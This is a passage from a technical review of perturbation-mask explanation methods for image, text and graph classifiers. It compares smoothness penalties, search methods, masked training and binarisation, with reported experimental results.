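Replacing the removed parts with a blurred copy of the photograph prevents the stripes in the sky. The masked image differs from the original by (1 − m)(r − x), and where the photograph x is already smooth, the blurred copy r is almost the same as x, so no mask can produce a pattern there. This approach assumes that blurring removes the evidence, but Dabkowski and Gal point out that it does so poorly for scenes such as seashores and mountains, which a classifier may recognise by their coarse shapes and colours. They therefore switch at random between blur and a random colour with added noise, so that a mask cannot be fitted to one replacement. Gupta and colleagues fill the removed parts with pixels from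 a random training photograph, which makes the task harder because the kept region must produce the label despite the other picture.

Fong and Vedaldi reduce the number of mask values to adjust from 50,176 to 784 by learning a low-resolution 28 by 28 mask and enlarging it eightfold in each direction. This assumes that the evidence comes in patches at least about eight pixels wide. They also shift the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search, so a pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect. Real evidence only a pixel or two wide would lose its effect too. The noise in I-GOS relies on a similar assumption, that small disturbances disrupt adversarial patterns but not real evidence.

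A total-variation penalty, such as the smoothness penalty in I-GOS, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask entries. In a 10 by 10 binary mask that keeps the left half, 10 pairs of neighbours differ. In a checkerboard, which also keeps 50 entries, all 180 pairs differ, so its penalty is 18 times as large. The penalty therefore favours masks with a few connected regions, even if the classifier's evidence is scattered.

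Dabkowski and Gal also train a single network to produce the masks for all images. They argue that a mask learned for a single image overfits to that image. The network has to work for many images, which they say makes adversarial patterns less likely, though it could still learn to produce them.

Another drawback of penalties, according to Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, is that confidence, size and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. Their method fixes the size instead. To keep half of a four-pixel image, for example, it sorts the mask entries and compares them with 0, 0, 1, 1. Entries of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 give a squared error of 0.15, and a large weight on this error forces the mask close to the required size.

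The masks are smooth by construction. The program adjusts a coarser helper mask, and each entry in the final mask is roughly the largest nearby helper value after weighting by distance. The final mask therefore can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the weights do. Averaging would also produce smooth masks, but it would lower isolated entries of 1, while taking the maximum leaves them at 1.

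Fong and colleagues repeat the search at several mask sizes and choose the smallest mask that gives at least the original score. They call it extremal because no smaller mask should reach that score. That claim holds only among sufficiently smooth masks, and only if the search found the best mask at every size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee on a non-convex problem. In their experiments, the score rose consistently with mask size up to the chosen size for 98.45% of photographs. A good search should produce this pattern, but so could a search that always fell short by a similar amount.

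Kolek and colleagues drop the smoothness rule in ShearletX, one of the methods in the StartGrad experiments. ShearletX represents the photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are small elongated wave patterns, each with a position, scale and direction. The mask multiplies the strengths of these patterns instead of the pixels. As the patterns get finer, their strengths fall slowly near an edge and very fast in smooth areas. Multiplying the strengths by numbers between 0 and 1 can't turn a fast decline into a slow one, so the mask can't create new edges. Kolek and colleagues prove this for idealised images with unlimited resolution.

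For real images, the hallucination score measures artefacts by dividing the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation by the number in the original. If the photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 300, the score is 0.15. On 500 photographs, pixel masks without a smoothness rule had extremely high scores, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored almost zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks on average but far below the worst unsmoothed masks.

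The ShearletX experiments also used a ratio like the one in the StartGrad experiments: preserved class probability divided by the share of the image's information kept. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three versions of this ratio. When information was measured by entropy, the unsmoothed pixel masks scored highest, so the masks with the most artefacts again looked best on a measure close to the objective.

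ShearletX is based on the assumption that misleading evidence takes the form of new edges, so it can still distort colours or remove details that count against the label. It is also five times slower than smooth pixel masks. Kolek and colleagues used 300 updates, and the StartGrad experiments suggest that this is often too few for ShearletX with the usual mask initialisation.

### What smoothness can hide

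A smoothness penalty favours smooth masks regardless of what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises an animal by thin hairs scattered across its coat, an accurate mask would be scattered too. But the penalty increases the loss for such a mask, so the search may return one blob over the body. Someone who sees the blob can't tell whether its shape comes from the classifier or from the penalty.

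Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave no useful mask for very small objects, and they blame the size and smoothness penalties. Smooth masks also work poorly when relevant and irrelevant details overlap. Kolek and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only ShearletX separated the harp from the child in a photograph of a child playing a harp. This suggests that the classifier can recognise the harp without a person playing it.

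Too much smoothing can move the mask. In an example from Sagemüller and Verdier, a heavily smoothed mask for a photograph of a dog settled in a corner of the image, with its peak in front of the dog's nose. The mask still covered enough of the head to preserve the label. They explain that in a corner, about three quarters of the mask's sloping edge lies outside the image and adds nothing to the penalty. They know of no way to tell in advance how much smoothing a mask needs.

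### Masks for labels the model rejects

People find smooth masks more natural, which is an argument about plausibility. Gupta and colleagues give a reason for smoothness that does not depend on appearance. In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove a false one. They treat a mask as a proof that the model assigns a certain label, and they require a mask for every label, not only the predicted one.

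Let p be the model's confidence in a label on the original photograph, and let g be the insertion score of the mask for that label, with grey in place of the hidden pixels. Then

completeness = g/p and soundness = p/g

with both values capped at 1. (Lower limits on the probabilities stop very unlikely labels from dominating.) Completeness is low if the mask fails to support a label that the model gives, and soundness is low if the mask supports a label more strongly than the model does.

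For one photograph, the model's confidence is 0.67 in "desk" and 0.13 in "desktop computer". With a weak smoothness penalty, the mask for "desktop computer" has an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the model's confidence in that label, and a soundness of 0.44. Making the penalty ten times as strong lowers the insertion score to 0.15 and raises the soundness to 0.89, while completeness for "desk" falls only from 1 to 0.97.

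Smoothing does not completely solve the problem. One classifier recognised a photograph of a bird with at least 99% confidence and gave "frog" a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Even with a total-variation penalty, Gupta and colleagues found a mask for "frog" with an insertion score of 0.71.

The next table shows results for 1,000 photographs from ten classes. Completeness and soundness are the scores for the worst label in each photograph, averaged over all the photographs. The first four rows are versions of Gupta and colleagues' own method, which uses the preservation objective.

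| Mask | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, strong smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Full resolution, strong penalty | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Low resolution, weak penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Low resolution, strong penalty, grey replacement | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's method | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random values | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

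Weaker restrictions raised the insertion score here, whereas removing the smoothness penalty lowered it in the I-GOS experiment. The results differ because I-GOS optimises deletion, while these masks optimise preservation, which is close to insertion. The insertion score can therefore reveal an adversarial deletion mask but is a poor check on a preservation mask. For the preservation masks, the damage appears as lower soundness.

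Soundness means little without completeness, since random values scored 0.69 on soundness alone. A method can also raise its soundness by returning the top label's mask for every label. When Gupta and colleagues tried this with their own method, soundness rose considerably and completeness did not fall.

The linear classifier shows why a smoothness rule helps. The mask for "not a robin" works because the search can pick out the 400 opposing features one by one. If the 1,000 features are shuffled and a mask must keep 300 neighbouring ones, a typical run contains about 180 supporting and 120 opposing features, so its total is positive, like that of the whole input. Fewer than 1% of shuffles contain any run with a negative total. Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. The shuffled evidence has no smooth structure, so the rule helps only by leaving the search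 less room to choose favourable features.

### Labels encoded in the choice of parts

The choice of which parts to keep can reveal the label, even if every kept part is genuine. The most extreme case comes from methods that train a selector network, which sees the whole input and chooses a few parts, together with a predictor network, which guesses the label from those parts. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected a single pixel out of 784 in each image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

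The brightness of one pixel reveals very little about a digit. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded the label in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7. When a separate classifier, trained on randomly masked images, received the same pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution for such a pair of networks, with a suitable size penalty, never selects more than one feature per input.

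The same training can leave out features that the label depends on. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature decides which group of other features determines the label. L2X selected this deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases. The selector can use the feature to choose the right group without selecting it, because the predictor can tell from the group which rule to apply. REAL-X, a method whose predictor learns from random selections instead of the selector's choices, selected the deciding feature every time.

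A mask learned for one input on a fixed model cannot create a code like this, because the model is not trained to decode it. The L2X result is therefore only indirect evidence against the masks discussed here. A fixed model can still respond to a shape it already recognises, such as the outline of the artificial barn.

Selective omission is a more direct threat. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that an explanation made for a chosen label can make that label look more likely than it is. In its example, a model gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on a discharge note that says the patient "denies chest pain". An explanation that leaves out "denies" may make the chance appear to be 80%. A preservation loss that rewards high confidence would be lower for the misleading explanation. The effect also occurs in photographs. In a picture of a porcupine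 shown by Fong and colleagues, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole.

*Don't be fooled* recommends explanations that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their original values. One measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. For the patient, a shift from 55% to 80% gives

0.55 · log(0.55/0.80) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.20) ≈ 0.16

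so the exaggeration now has a cost. Losses that compare the masked output with the original one have a similar effect.

A mask that matches the full input's probabilities can still leave out the evidence against the label. In the linear classifier, any 200 supporting features alone give a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, the same as the full input. If the loss also has a small size penalty, a mask that keeps only those 200 has a lower loss than one that keeps all 1,000 features, even though it hides the 400 that count against the label.

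Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, look for what these cases have in common. They define encoding through conditional dependence, which roughly means that the choice of parts carries information about the label beyond what the values of those parts carry. In the digit example, nearly all the information about the label is in the pixel's position.

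### When odd pixels are real evidence

The best objection to blaming the objective is that a strange mask may describe the classifier correctly. A classifier can be confident when it sees only a few scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person, a behaviour known as overinterpretation. Calling a mask that reflects this behaviour an artefact would confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts explain part of a network's behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues note that what looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network's decision.

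The objection is right that such a mask reveals something true about the model, namely how it would respond to the masked image. But the model may have relied on something else in the original image. With the right mask, the classifier gives "frog" a high confidence on the bird photograph, although it gave "frog" almost none on the original, so there was no prediction of "frog" for the mask to explain. A mask for "bird" that restores the label could likewise show only what the classifier would accept as a bird.

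A strange-looking mask sometimes shows the real cause of a prediction. Adversarial examples are images with faint noise added to make a classifier give the wrong label. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks for such images, and the masks looked abnormal. Using only the masks, a second classifier could tell clean images from adversarial ones with 93.6% accuracy. When Fong and Vedaldi applied the masks to the adversarial images, the original label returned as the top prediction in 41% of cases. Rejecting every strange-looking mask would have discarded useful explanations here.

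If the classifier relied on the marked region, the exact outline of the mask and the choice of replacement should not matter, so one can test this by changing them. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their learned masks, binarised them and applied them to 5,000 photographs, replacing the marked region with a constant colour, noise or blur. The classifier's confidence fell quickly with all three, although the masks had been learned with blur alone. This is good evidence that the masks did not depend on one finely tuned pattern.

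A plain box over the region is a simpler test because it has no fine pattern. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each separately, and covering the spoon lowered the classifier's confidence more. The classifier did rely on the spoon, even though the mask looked wrong. When they looked at some of the dataset's images for this label, they found more spoons than jars.

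One can also test a preservation mask by filling the kept positions with pixels from an unrelated photograph. If the label survives, as it probably would for the artificial barn, the mask's shape is supplying the evidence. If the label disappears, but the original pixels preserve it with several different replacements for the rest of the image, then those pixels do support the label, however odd they look. The classifier still may not have needed them in the full photograph, just as it does not need both robins when either one is enough.

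## Whether a better optimum is a more faithful explanation

A search that reaches a lower loss should give a more faithful explanation if the problem with learned masks is poor local optima. If the problem is the objective, a better search may only exploit its flaws more effectively. The I-GOS results are consistent with both possibilities, because the biggest gains in loss did not bring the biggest gains in insertion score. In the broadest test on text, from 2021, Hase and colleagues compared several search methods using the same classifiers, scores and budget, then repeated the comparison on classifiers that had also been trained on masked text.

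### Gradient search against random search

They trained BERT on six text datasets, with ten random seeds each, and explained predictions for 500 test inputs per dataset. Each explanation was a binary mask over the words. They hid a word by setting the network's attention to it to zero. They averaged both scores over four mask sizes, keeping 5% to 50% of the words for sufficiency and removing 5% to 50% for comprehensiveness. For each mask size, a search method could use about 1,000 forward and backward passes in total.

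The gradient search adjusts one number per word, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of keeping that word. In each update, it draws a binary mask from these probabilities, runs the model on the masked text, and changes the numbers so that the masked text better preserves the prediction. A penalty keeps the expected share of kept words near 5%. Random search draws masks of the required size and returns the best one. Ordered search uses a quarter of its budget to compute LIME's word weights, then tries masks in order of their total weight.

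Parallel local search runs ten searches with 100 masks each. Each search starts from a random mask, swaps a kept word for a hidden one, and moves to the new mask only if it scores better. With two words kept from "a slow but moving film", a search at "slow, film" might try "moving, film" and stay there if the confidence in "positive" rose. The searches share a record of the masks they have tried, so they never score the same one twice. A search can still get stuck, but using ten different starts makes it less likely that they all end at a poor mask.

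The table gives the results for ordinarily trained models, in percentage points of confidence.

| Dataset (average words) | Sufficiency: gradient | Random | Parallel local | Comprehensiveness: gradient | Random | Parallel local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (24) | 17.55 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 53.15 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ (120) | 5.12 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 30.04 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| FEVER (279) | 0.66 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 19.26 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
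| MultiRC (315) | −0.09 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 20.16 | 35.29 | 39.95 |
| Evidence Inference (482) | −10.57 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 31.73 | 42.81 | 56.31 |

Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so gradient search did worse than random search every time. It also did worse in all ten comparisons on the models trained on masked text, for a total of 20 out of 20 in the main table. Parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten of its comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine.

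This does not show that gradient descent on an ordinary soft mask is worse than guessing. The gradient search estimated each slope from a single sampled mask, so its updates were noisy. Each update needed a forward and a backward pass, which limited the search to fewer than 500 updates. The penalty targeted 5% of the words even when the score required 50%. Hase and colleagues also tuned the settings only for sufficiency on BoolQ.

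The paper is also inconsistent about which mask the gradient search returns. It is the last one according to the main text, but the best one found in checks every 20 updates according to the appendix. Even with those checks, the gradient search compared only about 24 candidates on the actual score, whereas random search compared 1,000. A gradient search that scored every mask it sampled might have done better.

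Short texts also favour random search. Keeping 5% of a 24-word SNLI input means keeping two words, and 1,000 random draws cover nearly all of the 276 possible pairs. But the small number of choices cannot explain the results on longer texts. There are more than 3.6 billion ways to keep six words of a 120-word BoolQ passage, and gradient search still did worse than random search on both scores.

### How far each method was from the best mask

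A program can find the true optimum for very short sentences by trying every mask. Hase and colleagues did this for the 500 shortest test sentences in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. The next table shows how far each method fell short of the optimum on ordinary models, again in percentage points.

| Method | Sufficiency shortfall | Comprehensiveness shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 0.00 | 0.01 |
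| Ordered search | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Random search | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Taylor search | 1.00 | 10.64 |
| LIME | 2.89 | 3.87 |
| Anchors | 4.35 | 26.26 |

(Anchors looks for a set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction when the other words change.)

The problem was easy for random search because a ten-word sentence has at most 252 masks of any one size. The results do not include gradient search, so its distance from the optimum is unknown. The nearest substitute is Taylor search, which also swaps words but uses the gradient at the current mask to predict which swap will help most. Even with so few possible masks, it fell more than ten points short on comprehensiveness. The gradient at a binary mask was evidently a poor guide to the effect of swapping whole words.

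### When the best-scoring mask misleads

Several of the best sufficiency scores are negative, so the masks exaggerated the prediction, as did the explanation that left "denies" out of the discharge note. On Evidence Inference, the masks from parallel local search raised the confidence by about 21 points on average. On MultiRC, gradient search left the average confidence almost unchanged, yet it ranked below random search, which raised the average by seven points. The average may hide rises and falls that cancel out. The better searches therefore ranked higher partly because they exaggerated the prediction more.

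A mask can also be optimal yet omit most of what the model used. The supplement to the paper discusses De Cao and co-authors' example of a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 8, 1, the smallest subset that preserves the answer is a single 8. De Cao and co-authors found that a trained model did count all the 8s and 1s, so a mask that kept all five digits would have been more faithful. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault lies in the objective, not the search. If "used by the model" had a precise definition, one could search for the mask that satisfies it.

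The best evidence that optimising a score can improve an explanation comes from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). Zhou and Shah used beam search to look for the ranking of words with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Beam search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On sentences averaging 19 words, it reached a difference of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the other methods.

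Zhou and Shah were concerned about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it, so they tested the rankings on scores that the search had not targeted. Beam search also did well on these scores on average. It was competitive on tests with known answers, and they found no strong evidence that it exploited the model adversarially. However, the untargeted scores also depend on how the model responds to deleted words, so they may share the same distortions. Zhou and Shah studied one sentiment classifier and left gradient descent to future work.

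### Training on masked inputs

To show how random starting weights can affect an explanation, Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in this training. Suppose two models with different random seeds both give "good" a 95% chance of being positive. If one gives the mask token 50% and the other 90%, the importance of "good" is 45 points in the first model and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

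They accept that replacing the word caused the drop in confidence, but object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, not its initial weights. So they trained additional models on two copies of every text, both with the same label, one complete and one with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words kept at random. This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on randomly masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

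The explanation scores often got worse. With parallel local search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, sharply on BoolQ (from 72.78 to 47.80) but only slightly on SNLI (from 87.95 to 86.18). Sufficiency worsened from −1.65 to 14.16 on SNLI but improved slightly on BoolQ and FEVER. A weaker search cannot explain all of this, because scores also worsened on the short SST-2 sentences, where exhaustive search finds the best mask for both kinds of model. There, the highest possible comprehensiveness fell from 56.29 to 49.26, and the best possible sufficiency worsened from −0.91 to 2.68.

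Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach when masked inputs are out-of-distribution, because masks that push the confidence towards 0 or 1 are then easier to find. A better optimum on an ordinary model may thus partly reflect behaviour that training never shaped. The SNLI result fits this well. The task is to judge how two sentences relate, so a model given only a few of their words should usually be less confident, yet the ordinary models were slightly more confident on the best fragments than on the full sentences.

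Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because training on masked text teaches a model to use whatever evidence remains, making it less dependent on any particular group of words. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", such a model can still recognise it as negative when one of them is missing. Its lower score would then reflect a real change in how the model works, not the removal of an artefact. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that gradient search was also weak on models trained on masked text.

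### Whether retraining changes the subject

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) objects to tests that remove words and then retrain the model, because the results describe the retrained model and not the one in use. The same objection applies to training a second model on masked text to explain a classifier that is already deployed, but not to deploying the model trained on masked text, as the paper proposes.

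They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 datasets. In half of each training batch, they masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. This did not lower the model's performance on complete texts. They then compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on masked validation texts. This training was the only kind for which the statistical test consistently found no sign that the masked texts were out-of-distribution, although such a test can never prove that they were in-distribution.

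With these models, beam search again did well on the score it optimised. Madsen and colleagues measured how much further performance falls when they mask the highest-ranked words instead of random ones. On SST-2, beam search scored 56.4%, masking one word at a time scored 51.6%, and integrated gradients scored 31.8%. On bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering dataset, all three scored between 40% and 41.1%, so a direct search for the best ranking does not always score much higher. The researchers could not test whether masked training had made the explanations more faithful, because they consider the measure invalid on an ordinary model.

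*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan can change a classifier's answer from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. The paper introduces a newer method, MCal, that corrects this bias without changing the network's weights. MCal replaces the network's raw class scores z with Wz + b, fitting W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. The fitting problem is convex. In tests on medical images, tables and questions, including questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, MCal often removed more of the bias than retraining did.

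MCal weakens the case that only retraining can deal with unfamiliar masked inputs, but it still changes the outputs being explained. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) explanations had better sufficiency after the correction. Some of that improvement follows from MCal's design, because it is trained to give the original answer on masked inputs regardless of which parts are missing.

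### Models that choose their own sufficient features

Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, criticise random masking during training because it may hide exactly the features that determine the label. In their alternative, sufficient subset training, the model learns to choose which features to keep. It has two outputs, a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. It keeps the features whose number is at least 0.5, replaces the rest, and runs a second time on the result. The training loss is

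prediction error + λ · (error in reproducing the first prediction) + ξ · (sum of the feature numbers)

The second term makes the selected features sufficient, and the third keeps the selection small. The replacement can be a fixed value, a random value, or the most damaging value within a small range around the original.

For images, Bassan and colleagues compared these models with Fong and Vedaldi's gradient-based masks on ordinary models. They made the most damaging small changes to the unselected pixels and recorded how often the label stayed the same.

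| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image kept, gradient mask | 40.4% | 60.7% | 79.0% |
| Image kept, sufficient subset training | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Label preserved, gradient mask | 97.6% | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Label preserved, sufficient subset training | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Change in model accuracy, in points | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

The trained selections are much smaller and take a tiny fraction of a second, while a gradient mask for an ImageNet photograph took over four minutes. But on ImageNet the trained selections preserved the label less often, and the model lost accuracy. The two methods also explain different models, one of which had been trained against the kind of change used in the test. The unselected pixels change only slightly, so most of the picture remains, and a good score does not show that the selected 0.5% would be enough alone.

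On film reviews, the trained model kept 29% of the words, and its prediction stayed the same in 98.1% of cases when mask tokens replaced the rest. SIS, a search method applied to an ordinary model, kept 23% and did almost as well, at 97.9%. On SNLI, the trained model scored 95.9% and SIS 49.3%, but the trained model kept 39% of the words and SIS only 13%.

Very small selections may also act as a code for the label, as L2X's single pixels did. When random values replaced the unselected pixels, the digit model kept 0.65% of the image, about five of 784 pixels, and preserved the label in 99.1% of cases. The network learns both to choose pixels and to interpret them, so its selection might be nearly optimal for the loss without showing how it made the first prediction.

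### Newer comparisons of gradient masks and discrete search

More recent comparisons use language models that can also process images. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of iGOS++ with EAGLE, a greedy search over image regions. At each step, EAGLE adds the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: how probable the model's original words are given only the selected regions, and how improbable they are when those regions are removed.

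EAGLE had better insertion and deletion scores than iGOS++ for all four models tested, both on image captions and on questions about images. For captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, its insertion score was 0.701 against 0.560 for iGOS++, and its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.460 against 0.507. EAGLE was much slower, at 436 seconds against 63, but needed 18 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 97.

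In one comparison, Gu and colleagues found that discrete search was no slower than iGOS++. They took cases where a model had answered wrongly about whether an object was in an image, and looked for a mask that would correct the answer. Their sampling method, described earlier as a way to start a greedy search, here returned one mask directly. It corrected 255 of 270 errors by Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 288 of 300 by LLaVA-1.5 7B. iGOS++ corrected 196 and 211, even though it could try masks of many sizes. The sampling method took about 16 seconds per case on Qwen and 22 on LLaVA, while iGOS++ took about 22 on both.

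These results suggest that the advantage of discrete search extends beyond BERT and short texts. However, they do not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because iGOS++ learns a mask under size and smoothness penalties, while the discrete methods choose among whole regions and directly optimise quantities close to the final score. Correcting an answer is a more practical test than an insertion score, but it does not show what caused the original error, because the search selects a mask by how the model responds to it and the test measures the same kind of response.

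### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary only the search method. It could use a classifier trained on masked inputs before deployment and divide each input into about 20 parts, few enough for the exhaustive search described earlier. Gradient descent and parallel local search would minimise the same loss with the same replacement for masked parts, and gradient descent would run from several starts until it converged.

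The experiment would also need a test of faithfulness that neither method had optimised, such as one using a different replacement that the classifier was also trained on. If masks closer to the true minimum consistently scored better on this test, poor optima would be making explanations less faithful. If the best mask scored no better than masks with clearly higher losses, a stronger optimiser would not help, and researchers would need to change the objective.

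## Whether a soft mask still holds once it is made binary

Gradient descent lowers the loss over soft masks, but a user usually reads the result as a list of parts to keep. The soft mask's loss may be a poor measure of how well those parts alone preserve the prediction. Suppose the link between Ana and Ben has the mask value m, and the model's confidence in "basketball" is 4m(1 − m). The confidence reaches its maximum of 1 at m = 0.5, so that is the best soft mask for preserving "basketball". But a real graph either has the link or lacks it, and rounding the mask to 1 or 0 gives a confidence of 0.

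Even a linear GNN can behave like this. The confidence equals 4m − 4m². Ben's message to Ana could contribute 4m, and a message from Ana to Ben and back could contribute −4m² because it crosses the link twice. In a real graph m is 0 or 1, so m² equals m and the two contributions cancel. At fractional weights m² is smaller than m, so the confidence is positive.

### Evidence that exists only at fractional weights

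*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* calls this the "introduced evidence" problem, in which any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain. The stripes in the sky are an example from images. According to the survey, binary masks avoid the problem because they introduce no new numbers. That is true of the edge weights, but a binary mask can still produce a graph unlike any in the training data, such as a chemically implausible molecule.

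Vu and Thai (2020) make a stronger objection in *PGM-Explainer*. Some GNNs, such as GraphSAGE and GIN (the graph isomorphism network), use the list of edges only to decide which messages to add up. Vu and Thai argue that fractional edges are "not well-defined" for these networks, so GNNExplainer would fail on them. In one of their own experiments, on graphs made from handwritten digits, they could not run GNNExplainer because the network's code did not accept fractional edges.

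A program can compute with fractional edges by multiplying each message by its mask value before adding the messages together, as PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer does. A better objection is that the network was trained only on whole edges, so its output on fractional ones may be arbitrary.

PGM-Explainer avoids fractional edges. It repeatedly picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records whether the predictions change. It then fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, to these records. On an artificial dataset where no single neighbour reveals a node's role, it found the right nodes with an accuracy of 0.953, against 0.612 for GNNExplainer. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to soft masks. PGM-Explainer can also introduce evidence that was not in the original graph, since the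 average of a yes-or-no feature is a fraction.

Other methods search over binary masks directly. *Zorro* (2021) greedily selects nodes and features and fills in the rest with random noise. Causal Screening greedily adds edges, and SubgraphX explores subgraphs with a tree search, which the survey says takes more computation. All three score the kind of mask the user sees, so they need no conversion afterwards.

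### Networks trained only on whole edges

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, measured how fractional edge weights affect a trained graph convolutional network (GCN), which scales each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge. The network had learned to tell whether a graph contains a house or a ring motif. It classified one example correctly when every edge had weight 1. When they set the motif's edges to 0.9 and all the others to 0.3, much as a good explanation would, it misclassified the same example.

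Rounding the mask would not have solved this. Accuracy was also low when the motif's edges had full weight and the others had almost none, which is close to the binary mask an explainer is supposed to find. The network had never been trained on a motif without its surroundings, so fractional weights and missing edges each make the input differ from the training data.

Their remedy, STORE, trains a second network, the surrogate, to handle weighted graphs. An explainer first ranks the edges. STORE gives the top 90% random weights around a higher average and the rest random weights around a lower one, then trains the surrogate on both the original and the weighted graphs. It repeats this with the top 70% and the top 50%, and the final explainer works on the surrogate.

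The surrogate helped PGExplainer much more than GNNExplainer. Across five datasets with known answers, it raised PGExplainer's average AUC from 0.66 to 0.76, but GNNExplainer's only from 0.62 to 0.64. On GIN, the type of network Vu and Thai had in mind, GNNExplainer ranked edges close to chance, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, and the surrogate raised them only to between 0.51 and 0.59. If unfamiliar weights were GNNExplainer's main problem, training on such weights should have helped more.

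The surrogate is also a different model from the original network. The two gave the same label for 93.5% of test graphs in the house-and-ring data, but for only 80.3% in MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. So for about one in five MUTAG molecules, an explanation of the surrogate's label applies to a prediction the original network did not make. Even when the labels agree, the two networks may have used different edges. Their top-ranked edges overlapped by 76.8% on MUTAG.

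Chen and colleagues prove that both networks share one explanation under three conditions: the task has a unique explanation, adding more of the graph never changes that explanation, and both networks are nearly as accurate as possible on a task with almost no unavoidable error. A photograph with two robins breaks the uniqueness condition. On MUTAG the two networks were only 77% and 79% accurate, so the theorem gives little assurance there.

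A more serious problem is that the surrogate can hide a fault in the original network. On MUTAG, the original network stayed accurate when the edges of the known chemical groups had low weights and the background edges had high weights, which suggests that it relied on the background. A faithful mask should show this. The surrogate learned to rely more on the edges marked as explanatory, so its masks may match the known groups better because the surrogate no longer has the original's fault. A better match raises the AUC, which compares the mask with the known groups and not with the original network's computation.

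### Pushing the mask towards 0 and 1

Instead of changing the model, one can change the search so that it ends at a binary mask. GNNExplainer uses an entropy penalty for this, but according to the survey its final masks are still soft. In the example with confidence 4m(1 − m), if the loss is minus the confidence and the penalty has its default weight of 1, the total is −1 + 0.69 = −0.31 at m = 0.5 and 0 at both m = 0 and m = 1, so the fractional value is still the best.

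*RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) looks for edge deletions that change a prediction and uses the penalty β·m(1 − m), averaged over the edges. In the one-edge example, the total loss becomes (β − 4)·m(1 − m), which has its minimum at 0.5 when β is below 4 and at 0 and 1 when β is above 4. To choose β safely, one would have to know how much the model can gain from fractional weights. Even a penalty strong enough to make every mask entry 0 or 1 does not guarantee that the mask is a good explanation.

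Sampling takes a different approach. Gumbel-Softmax, called Gumbel-Sigmoid when each part is simply kept or removed, draws nearly binary masks in a way that still lets gradients through. For each part the program stores a number t, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and computes

m = σ((t + log(u/(1 − u)))/τ)

where τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, m becomes 1 with probability σ(t) and 0 otherwise. With t = 0 and u = 0.7, for example, m is 0.70 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9998 at a temperature of 0.1.

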